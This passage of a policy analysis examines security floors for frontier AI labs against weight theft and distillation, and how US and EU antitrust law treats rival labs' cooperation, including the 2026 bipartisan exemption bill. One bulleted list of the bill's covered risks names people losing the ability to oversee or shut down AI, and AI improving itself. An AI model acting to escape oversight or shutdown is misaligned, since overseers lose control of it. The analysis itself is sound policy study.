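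Testing costs rise steeply at the higher levels. If testers needed the same resources as the attackers in RAND's table, one test at each of five labs would cost up to $5 million at SL3, $50 million at SL4 and $5 billion at SL5. Even then, the testers would lack the access that intelligence agencies build up over decades. At SL3, a floor can therefore require an outcome that testers check directly. Above that level, it would have to rely more on inspectors who check that specific controls are in place. A successful theft in a test proves that a lab is below the floor, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the lab meets it.

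Inspectors need wide access, which labs are reluctant to give. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi reports that they are giving less, in order to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk reports would stop a company determined to game them. Labs may find security inspections easier to accept, since an inspector can check who can copy a model's weights without learning how the lab trained it. Checking the compartments that hold algorithmic secrets is harder, because the inspector may have to see the secrets.

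Testing can show that a security floor requires only what labs already do. If every lab passes easily in the first year, the floor is probably too low or the test is too weak. Testing can't make a lab join if it chooses to stay out.

### Conditions set by buyers, cloud providers and insurers

Labs' customers and suppliers can make security a condition of their contracts, even with labs that have signed no pledge. Section 1513 gives the Pentagon this role. A lab can avoid the requirements by not seeking Pentagon contracts, or it may build a separate, well-protected system for the Pentagon and leave the rest of its network unchanged. The Pentagon has more power over a cheating contractor than a voluntary body would, because it can end the contract. It also has no commercial reason to set the floor at what labs already do, although its duty to consider the downsides of slower development lets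 labs argue for leniency.

Cloud providers could refuse to host the training of very capable models without agreed protections. This would affect smaller labs that rent their computing power, but not a lab that builds its own data centres. Providers can detect some breaches themselves, such as an unexpectedly large transfer out of a protected cluster. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI as well as renting out computing power. A provider that imposes strict conditions may also lose a customer to one that doesn't, so providers face competitive pressure much as the labs do. They would also have to improve their own security first, because RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4's requirements for storing weights.

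An insurer could charge a well-protected lab less, or refuse to cover a careless one. It would have good reason to check a lab's defences, since it pays if they fail. But insurers price only the losses they might have to pay. If nobody can trace an attack on a power grid back to a stolen model, the lab's premium won't reflect the damage. Insurance therefore works better for a security floor against criminals, whose thefts lead to lawsuits and ransom demands, than for one against foreign intelligence services. A rich lab can also go without insurance.

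Recruits can put pressure on labs too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this imitation a "Race to the Top" and acknowledges that it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. It should work for measures that candidates can see and approve of, which leaves out much of a lab's security.

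### The case for a legal mandate

A law can cover a lab that refuses to join a voluntary floor, and it can set penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is particularly true of theft, because a thief needs only one lab to steal from. Lawmakers can also consider harm to people outside the industry, which labs may ignore even when they cooperate perfectly.

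The US government already influences the labs without a law written for the purpose. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 under an export control order, and a secret review process that labs probably follow because resisting would be worse for them. A statute could replace some of this discretion with published duties that labs could plan for.

Critics reply that security is changing too fast for legislation. Karnofsky warns that premature rules could be badly designed and get in the way of progress. A statute that listed today's controls might still require them after better ones appeared. This is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against a law that names the attackers a lab must stop and lets an agency update the controls. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the Trump administration was considering a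 regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body that US brokers fund and must join. Such a regulator could draw on the labs' expertise, though the labs might use their influence to keep the floor low.

Federal law could also lower the existing floor. A draft of the Great American AI Act, which members of both parties released in June 2026, would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft's security standards would be voluntary. If Congress passed the draft in that form, companies might no longer have to publish the description of their security that SB 53 requires. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

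In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei goes further and argues that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. The law would set a minimum and the risk of lawsuits would give labs a reason to exceed it, though lawsuits help only when victims can trace the harm to a theft.

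### Fixed costs and smaller firms

A security floor may favour large companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a lab's size. RAND expects a lab at SL4 to have a security team of about 100 people or more. If each person cost $500,000 a year, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year. This is 10% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. The smaller lab would also need a larger share of its engineers to rebuild tools. A floor could therefore leave fewer labs at the frontier.

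Security floors could cover only large developers, as SB 53 and Anthropic's framework would. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should target companies rather than models or uses. They note that compute thresholds for individual models go out of date quickly, and that US law has long regulated entire companies in fields such as insurance and finance. Their approach suits security because algorithmic secrets belong to the whole company and spread through its staff and networks, so a rule that applied only to models above a certain size might miss them.

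If a security floor exempts labs with little revenue, a small lab with a model close to the frontier becomes the easiest target for thieves, who don't care how much the lab earns. Anthropic's test based on research spending covers a lab that spends heavily before it earns much. A lab that reached the frontier without spending much could still be exempt, so regulators would need a way to add companies when their models became capable enough.

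Revenue is also a misleading basis for comparison. A lab that can afford a $1 billion training run would add only 5% to that cost by spending $50 million on a security team. The fixed cost is a serious barrier for a company that hopes to reach the frontier with little money. Such a company might receive help with the cost or more time to comply, but exempting it permanently would leave a frontier model unprotected.

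Lau and colleagues describe an open letter in which more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argue that restricting models with published weights would concentrate power in a few developers. A security floor against theft need not restrict these models. SB 53 applies its security clause to unreleased weights, so a company can protect a model until it chooses to publish it. A government would need a separate rule to block the publication of a model it considered too dangerous. Some critics suspect more generally that the leading labs want regulation to protect them from competition, a suspicion central to the dispute over an antitrust exemption.

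### Lowering the cost through shared research

Governments and labs could also make security less burdensome, so that labs depend less on each other's cooperation. Shared research on security tools needs no enforcement, because a lab gains nothing by refusing a tool that saves it time.

Much of the necessary work is the same for every lab. Each needs debugging tools that don't expose the weights, vetted versions of common software, and hardware that can run a model without releasing it. If five labs each spend $40 million building similar tools, the total is $200 million, but a shared project might cost little more than $40 million. Left to themselves, labs tend to wait for someone else to pay, because a tool that anyone can use is a best-shot good, meaning that one successful effort is enough for everybody.

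Current funding is small. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million since 2023, about what RAND expects an SL4 attacker to spend on a single operation, though its members spend far more on their own security. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that works with labs on testing. That money would also pay for evaluating models and monitoring AI progress, so only part would go to security standards.

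Other parts of the draft deal more directly with theft. They would fund security improvements to widely used open-source software, on which the labs' systems also depend, and create a programme for public and private laboratories to test AI systems together. They would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, evaluate how well security protocols protect model weights. That review could help outsiders judge which level the labs have reached.

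Sharing security tools also has risks. A flaw in a tool that every lab uses could let a thief into all of them, and publishing the tool lets attackers study it. Funders could pay for two competing designs and share the most sensitive details only with vetted users. But a lab in another country might then be unable to use the tool and would remain an easier target.

Security tools that cause less delay make a security floor easier to accept, because a lab is less likely to fight a requirement that delays it by a week than one that delays it by two months. But research can't remove every delay, and a careless lab can still choose not to use the tools.

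## What competition law allows rival labs to agree on

Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, even when their purpose is good, and this includes agreements between rival labs on minimum security. Labs can usually warn each other about attackers and write a common security standard, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to delay training until all of them are secure. Most of the relevant law is American, because most leading labs are, but similar European rules apply to labs that sell in Europe.

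The restrictions apply to agreements, so a lab doesn't break them by tightening its security on its own or by copying a safeguard it read about in a rival's security policy. But if labs make conditional pledges, each promising to act only if the others do, a court would probably treat that as an agreement even if nobody signed a contract.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law on agreements between competitors. Its first section makes "every" contract "in restraint of trade" illegal. Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, since a company that promises its output to one buyer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore prohibit only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

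Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without studying their effects or the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se when they serve no wider joint project. Lawyers call these naked restraints.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example through higher prices or worse products. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating something none of them could make alone. They can still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

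Suppose two labs jointly develop a debugging tool that doesn't expose model weights. If they agree to keep its code confidential, the agreement supports a legitimate project, and a court would apply the rule of reason. If they also agree not to release new models for six months, the tool doesn't justify that second agreement, and a court might call the agreement a naked restraint.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) can sue to stop an illegal agreement and, in the clearest cases, prosecute companies and executives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times the harm they suffered, as Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline* explains. A federal promise not to sue therefore removes only part of the labs' risk.

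### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether rivals may restrict competition to protect the public. The society's code of ethics barred its 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers into cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

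The Court ruled against the society without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that courts applying the rule of reason may consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress had chosen competition as the national policy, and only Congress could make exceptions. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault" on that policy. It added that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act, because so many products can hurt people.

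The economic case for a security floor holds that competition makes the public less safe. Under *Professional Engineers*, a court can't accept this argument as a defence, however good the evidence. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably also stops the enforcement agencies from weighing safety against competition.

Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed that the society should lose but would have left open whether courts could consider benefits other than competition in cases about the professions. But the majority's view has lasted. In 2021 the Court relied on the case again when it refused to judge college sports by a more lenient standard because of their social value.

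The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and it noted that lower courts had upheld some safety-related marketing restrictions that did not harm competition. A lab could still argue that a security standard helps customers compare suppliers and gives them a better product, or that theft discourages investment. Both arguments are about competition, so a court could consider them. They are most convincing when each lab remains free to develop and release models as it likes.

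### How rivals can abuse a safety standard

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a private body that writes safety rules, the National Fire Protection Association. Its electrical code approved steel conduit, tubing that protects wiring in buildings, and many state and local governments adopted the code as law. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to approve its product too. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to a final vote at the annual meeting.

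Steel companies then agreed to pack the meeting with new members whose only role was to vote against plastic. They won the vote, and Indian Head sued. A jury awarded it $3.8 million, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion. Tripling raises that to $11.4 million.

Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, claimed the immunity that companies have when they jointly lobby the government. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the standards association was a private body whose members included competitors with money at stake. The Court also held that Allied Tube was not excused by having followed the association's rules. It reasoned that private standards can benefit competition only if safeguards stop interested members from biasing them.

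For AI labs, this means that writing a security standard doesn't count as lobbying, even if governments later adopt it. Suppose the largest labs wrote a rule that required every lab to own its data centre, although a rented one could be equally secure. A smaller lab that rents its computing power would have a complaint much like Indian Head's. Independent experts, published reasons and a right of appeal would make such a rule less likely and easier to correct.

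Labs can lobby Congress together for a mandatory minimum security standard. If Congress enacts one, the labs are complying with a law rather than an agreement among themselves, so antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to a legal mandate than to an equally strict private agreement.

### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

In January 1969 the DOJ sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over smog-control equipment. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to cooperate on the technology and share patents. The DOJ alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing it, and to install new devices only on a common date, even when some could have installed them sooner. On this account, a joint effort to reduce a public hazard had removed each company's incentive to solve the problem first.

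The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. They accepted a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides agree to without a trial. It barred them from agreeing to hold back or delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing pollution-control patents royalty-free. No court ruled on the facts, so the case is a weak precedent, but it shows that the DOJ may treat a joint delay in safety technology as collusion.

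The European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case in July 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills and average fluid consumption. The agreement removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

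EU law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as a restriction "by object", which is close to per se illegality in the United States, so it didn't have to show how much more the cars polluted as a result. It did not object to other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the fluid tanks, shared quality standards for the fluid and joint work on software.

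European law also gives companies a clearer way to defend an agreement by its benefits. An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts no more than it must and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to prove that they meet all four conditions. A shared minimum security standard could meet them more easily than a joint delay.

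Both cases bear on how labs should write a security floor. Rivals that agree to reach SL3 set a minimum, but if they also agree that no lab will exceed SL3 or reach it before the others, they do what the carmakers did. A lab that exceeds the floor should also be free to advertise this, since customers might reward it.

### Legal routes for cooperation

In 2000, the DOJ and FTC issued general guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which companies could consult until December 2024. The agencies would not challenge a collaboration if its participants had no more than 20% of any affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading labs acting together would probably have exceeded that threshold, but the guidelines also explained how officials would assess larger collaborations.

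The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* reports that the agencies considered the guidelines out of step with court decisions and methods of analysis. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidelines, which they were still working on in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Labs therefore have to rely on narrower routes.

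In an April 2014 policy statement, the DOJ and FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. The statement covers technical details such as a malware signature or a way to block the malware. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq points out that it doesn't settle questions about release dates or the pace of AI development. The statement also describes only how the two agencies intend to use their powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

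Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent or investigate an attack. This protection also applies in private lawsuits. The Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of future business plans.

As of November 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It had lapsed twice since autumn 2025, and Congress had renewed it only for short periods, Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not agreed. If the Act lapses again, labs can still cite the 2014 statement,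 but they lose the statutory protection against lawsuits.

The **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and production ventures, and to organisations that develop standards. If the participants notify the DOJ and FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. In the earlier example, the labs would owe $100 million instead of $300 million.

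The protection generally doesn't cover limits on research that members do outside the venture, so it wouldn't protect a promise to train models more slowly. It covers a standards organisation but not the companies that take part in its work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the notification process suits formal contracts better than quick exchanges between researchers. Its writers helped develop a bill that would protect such exchanges, so they have a reason to stress the limits of existing law, but this limit follows from how the process works.

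**DOJ business review letters.** Companies can describe a plan to the DOJ before they start and ask whether it intends to object. In 2000, the DOJ cleared an electricity research group's plan to exchange cybersecurity information. Several of the Chamber of Commerce's experts recommended this process for AI safety. It works best for a stable, well-defined plan such as a certification scheme. Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, which is too slow for an attack in progress. A letter states only the DOJ's present intention, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

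**Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government bring companies together when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Officials work out an agreement with the companies, attend their meetings and keep records. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Companies then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. The government used this process in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

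Of the existing routes, this one probably has the best chance of covering a joint delay. The theft of frontier models by a foreign state is easier for the government to present as a defence problem than most concerns about AI. But labs can't start the process on their own, and they would have to accept official supervision.

| Route | What it covers | Federal antitrust action | Private lawsuits |
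|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Sharing technical threat information | Unlikely | Still possible |
| 2015 Act, while in force | Threat indicators, defensive measures and related help | Barred | Barred |
| Cooperative research Act | Joint research, production and standards organisations | Possible under the rule of reason | Actual damages only, after notification |
| Business review letter | One plan described in advance | Unlikely if the DOJ approves | Still possible |
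| Defense Production Act | Actions under a government-approved agreement | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence |

### Sharing threat indicators

If five labs tell each other which internet addresses, malware and false identities a group of thieves is using, the 2015 Act protects the exchange while the Act is in force. When it is not in force, a court would apply the rule of reason. The antitrust risk is low either way, because labs learn almost nothing about a rival's prices or products from an attacker's internet address.

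Whether competition law allows labs to share security warnings depends on what else they disclose. A warning that thieves are targeting "the model we plan to release in March" reveals a launch date. Labs can lower the legal risk by using a standard form with no space for product plans, or by having an independent organisation remove such details before passing reports on.

The 2015 Act's protection is less certain when labs share information about distillation. Someone who distils a model may use ordinary accounts and break only the lab's terms of service, and the Act excludes some breaches of consumer terms from its definition of a cybersecurity threat. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

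The useful evidence concerns customers, which is part of the difficulty. If the labs agree on a list of accounts to close, they are jointly deciding whom to serve, which can look like a boycott. They take less legal risk if they share the evidence and each lab decides separately whether to close an account.

### Publishing a common set of controls

If the labs publish a list of controls for SL3 only as advice, the list resembles many other industry standards, and the legal risk is low. If they promise each other to follow it, they have agreed on part of how they make their products. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason in both cases.

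The court would ask whether the list of security controls leaves customers worse off or keeps competitors out. Security affects a lab's costs and speed, so a strict list has some effect on competition. But the labs would still set their own prices and decide what to build and when to release it. The legal risk rises if a control adds little security or if only the largest labs can meet it.

To reduce the risk, the labs could specify the result they want instead of a particular product. For example, they could require that "no single employee can copy the weights", which many designs can satisfy, rather than require one company's chip, which would exclude other suppliers. They could also invite comments from smaller labs and state that members may go beyond the listed requirements. If a standards organisation publishes the list and notifies the agencies, the organisation gets the protection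 of the cooperative research Act.

### Certification that buyers may require

An independent auditor could test labs against the list and certify those that pass. A bank might then buy only from certified labs, while another customer might accept an uncertified lab at a lower price. Courts would normally assess such a scheme under the rule of reason. Certification can help competition, because customers can't easily judge a lab's security themselves.

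The outcome depends on whether the tests are fair and the buyers are free to choose. *Allied Tube* shows the danger of letting companies with a stake in the result control it. The certifying organisation can be liable too. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible for the conduct of its volunteers, although it hadn't approved that conduct. The volunteers, one of whom worked for a manufacturer, had used the society's authority to suggest that a rival's boiler safety device was unsafe.

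A certification scheme is legally safer if the auditor has no financial tie to any lab, non-members can apply on the same terms as members, and a lab that fails can appeal. The scheme should accept alternative controls that work equally well. The fee should not exceed the cost of testing, because an amount that is trivial for Google may be considerable for a startup. The labs should let each customer decide whether to require a certificate.

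### Refusing to deal with uncertified labs

The risk rises sharply if the certified labs agree not to deal with anyone else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, might jointly refuse to rent computing power to a lab without a certificate. Lawyers call this a group boycott. Courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se, especially when the companies control something a competitor needs and have no plausible efficiency reason for withholding it. Courts judge many other boycotts under the rule of reason.

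The 1961 Supreme Court decision *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* is uncomfortably close to this example. A gas industry association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. The maker of a burner without the seal claimed that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for its product. The Court held that these claims, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act, despite the industry's concern for safety.

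If labs jointly refused to deal with an uncertified lab, a court's ruling would depend on how much computing power they control, whether the excluded lab could rent it elsewhere, and whether the refusal was necessary for security. The labs would have a much better case for withholding a sensitive security tool than for denying the excluded lab all computing power, because a leak of the tool could expose everyone who uses it.

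Each cloud provider can reduce the risk by setting its own conditions without consulting the others, but this weakens the minimum security standard because an uncertified lab may find another provider. A government rule that applied to all providers would close this gap without a boycott.

### Delaying training or release until all are secure

The riskiest case is an agreement among five labs that none will train or release its next model until all have reached SL4. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court found it to be a naked limit, the agreement would be illegal per se, whatever the labs' reasons. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

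The labs would argue that the delay was a necessary part of a joint security project and should therefore be judged under the rule of reason. They might still lose, because *Professional Engineers* rules out a general appeal to public safety. They would have to show that the delay benefited competition enough to justify it, and that no less restrictive agreement would have worked. The weakest-link problem might help them explain why every lab had to take part. But the plaintiffs would cite the smog case and the European decision, which both concerned rivals that held technology back together.

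The requirement to wait for every lab makes the agreement particularly hard to defend. Suppose four labs reach SL4 in January and the fifth reaches it in June. The four hold back their models for five months even though their security is ready, and customers wait too. The slowest lab controls when its rivals can release and has little reason to hurry.

The labs could instead agree that each may train as soon as it reaches SL4 itself. A court might still object, because this is an agreement about when competitors may produce. But it would delay only the labs that fall short of SL4, and the most secure lab could go first. The labs could reduce the legal risk further by making no joint promise about timing. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down with one in which labs invest together in safety research and each sets its own schedule. A lab can also announce on its own, as Anthropic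 did in November 2026, that it will delay training to improve security.

None of these changes produces the original agreement, in which every lab waits for the others. For that, labs would need a government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act or a new law, such as the 2026 bill that Just Security's writers helped develop.

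## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI labs

On 23 July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would let rival labs work together against theft and other AI dangers without breaking antitrust law. Seven weeks later, Amodei called for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss slowing down. Warning a rival about a hacker is very different from agreeing with it to train models more slowly, and antitrust law already distinguishes between them. Public debate, however, has often treated the bill and the waiver as one request.

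### The case for an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that antitrust law can discourage AI labs from sharing urgent safety information. Researchers at one lab may discover a danger that also affects rivals' models and needs a quick response. Whether they may lawfully discuss it with their counterparts depends on the details, so the lab's lawyers have to review those details before giving permission. The review takes time, and busy researchers may not bother to ask for one. The obstacle may be even larger for startups, which have fewer lawyers.

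The evidence that antitrust fears limit cooperation between AI labs is mostly indirect. Schnabel and Crane cite public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and off-the-record remarks by lab employees who blame their lawyers' caution. A lab that didn't want to help a rival could give the same explanation. Schnabel and Crane accept that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, but they consider antitrust fears a central factor.

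Their best example is distillation. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that the information needed to counter it is scattered across many companies. Each lab may see only a few of the accounts or network addresses that a distiller uses. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from going beyond cautious talks about how to identify distillation. He also said that it had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

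Meserole knows what the Forum's members discuss, so his testimony is stronger evidence than anonymous remarks, but he works for companies that would benefit from an exemption. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying. Both accounts can be true if that work was limited to identifying the copying. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of DOJ's antitrust division, declined to comment on the partnership and said only that his team monitored such matters, which would do little to reassure a cautious company lawyer.

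Schnabel and Crane also want labs to be able to restrict access to new models together. A lab can slow distillation by first offering a new model only to trusted customers. But if a rival sells a comparable model to anyone, a distiller can copy that one instead. So labs would have to restrict their releases jointly, and a court might treat that as an illegal limit on output.

They would welcome new guidance from DOJ and the FTC but don't think it would be enough, because it can't stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs or claims under state law. They point to cybersecurity, where Congress passed a law 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement. They concede that the law may have changed little about what was legal, but say it made the rules far clearer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny can deter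 useful cooperation, including joint safety tests and shared resources.

Schnabel and Crane disclose that they developed a legislative proposal on this subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Readers can check their legal arguments against the statutes, but will find it much harder to check how often lawyers block cooperation.

### What the bill would allow

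Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a matching bill in the House. It applies to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
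- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee AI or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits one of the four countries.

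The last category covers most of the security problem, because the bill counts both copying a model's weights and distilling the model as unauthorised access. But the bill would not cover a theft by an American competitor that only wanted to sell a similar product, unless the theft also created one of the other dangers.

The bill protects companies that exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, including software, hardware, data and staff. It also protects agreements between companies to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such a risk. Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send DOJ a written notice that describes the risk and the planned restriction.

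The companies would not need DOJ's approval. The bill sets no waiting period after the notice and no maximum length for a delay. DOJ would also have to keep the notice confidential, so customers and smaller competitors might not find out what the companies had agreed to.

*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, calls the protection a "targeted affirmative defense", which means that the companies must prove they qualify. They would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. A company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else.

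The exclusive-purpose test could be hard to pass. Suppose five labs delay their next models for six months while they improve security, and one chief executive writes in an email that he welcomes the break from competition. Plaintiffs would argue that the delay also served a commercial purpose. If a court agreed, the labs could owe three times the harm to customers. They might not know whether the exemption protected them until years after the delay.

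The attorney general could also ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The court could do so despite the exemption if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the attorney general might argue that a joint delay would let a Chinese lab take the lead.

Schnabel and Crane believe these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. However, the bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets and exchanging price information only from its protection for sharing information, not from its protection for joint delays. A court would probably still reject a price-fixing deal under the exclusive-purpose test, but a joint delay that happened to shut out a smaller competitor would be a harder case.

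### Why a security floor falls between the two parts

Neither part of the bill clearly covers a security floor. The table shows how the text seems to apply to different kinds of cooperation, although no court has interpreted it.

| What the labs do | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a state's hackers or distillers | Yes, as an exchange of information |
| Lend each other security tools or engineers | Yes, as assistance |
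| Compare security controls and audit results | Probably, as an exchange of information |
| Promise each other to reach SL3, with no promise about training or release | Unclear |
| Agree that none will train above a set capability until it reaches SL4 itself | Yes, after notice to DOJ |
| Agree that all will wait until the slowest lab reaches SL4 | Yes, after notice to DOJ |
| Jointly refuse to supply a lab that lacks a security certificate | Doubtful, because the first part excludes boycotts |

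A promise to reach SL3 is more than an exchange of information or assistance, so the first part may not cover it. The second part covers agreements, but only those that reduce risk by delaying or limiting AI. Labs could argue that their promise qualifies because SL3's rules limit how employees use a model. If neither part covers the promise, its legality would still depend on the rule of reason.

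The bill would therefore give clearer protection to a joint halt in training, which carries the greatest antitrust risk, than to a simple minimum standard. This difference may not matter much, because a court would probably accept a well-designed standard anyway. But labs that wanted certainty would have a reason to add a limit on training to their security agreement, even if the standard didn't require one.

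The bill could still help labs set up a floor by letting them compare defences, share the cost of tools and warn each other about failures without asking lawyers to review every conversation. Only a pacing agreement, or a floor that stops labs from training until they comply, needs the second part.

### The attempt to add it to the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, so members often try to attach other measures to it. On 18 June, Latta offered a version of the exemption for the House defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) required notice to both DOJ and the FTC. It also gave the agencies more control, because the exemption would not apply if either determined that companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.

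Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July. The Congressional Record (2026) says it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could consider it but hadn't yet acted on it. This version required notice only to the attorney general.

Both amendments protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The separate bill of 23 July also protects the agreement to delay itself. Within five weeks, the sponsors had made the text more permissive about slowing AI and removed the FTC from the notice process. Those changes make it harder to describe the bill as only a measure against theft, although Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a response to distillation. Google is the only frontier lab among the 14 organisations the press release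 lists as endorsers.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether that provision survived later negotiations. The House and Senate had still not agreed on a final defence bill in November.

The separate bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate version as in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The House version went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) recorded no further action by late August.

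### Amodei's waiver and the fear of moat-digging

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". His main concern is that companies need more time to make AI systems safe. The common standards could include protection against theft, but that isn't why he wants the waiver.

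FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded within days, stressing that he was giving his personal opinion. He did not name Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that it "sure sounds like moat-digging" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He objects that the regulations could keep competitors out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate.

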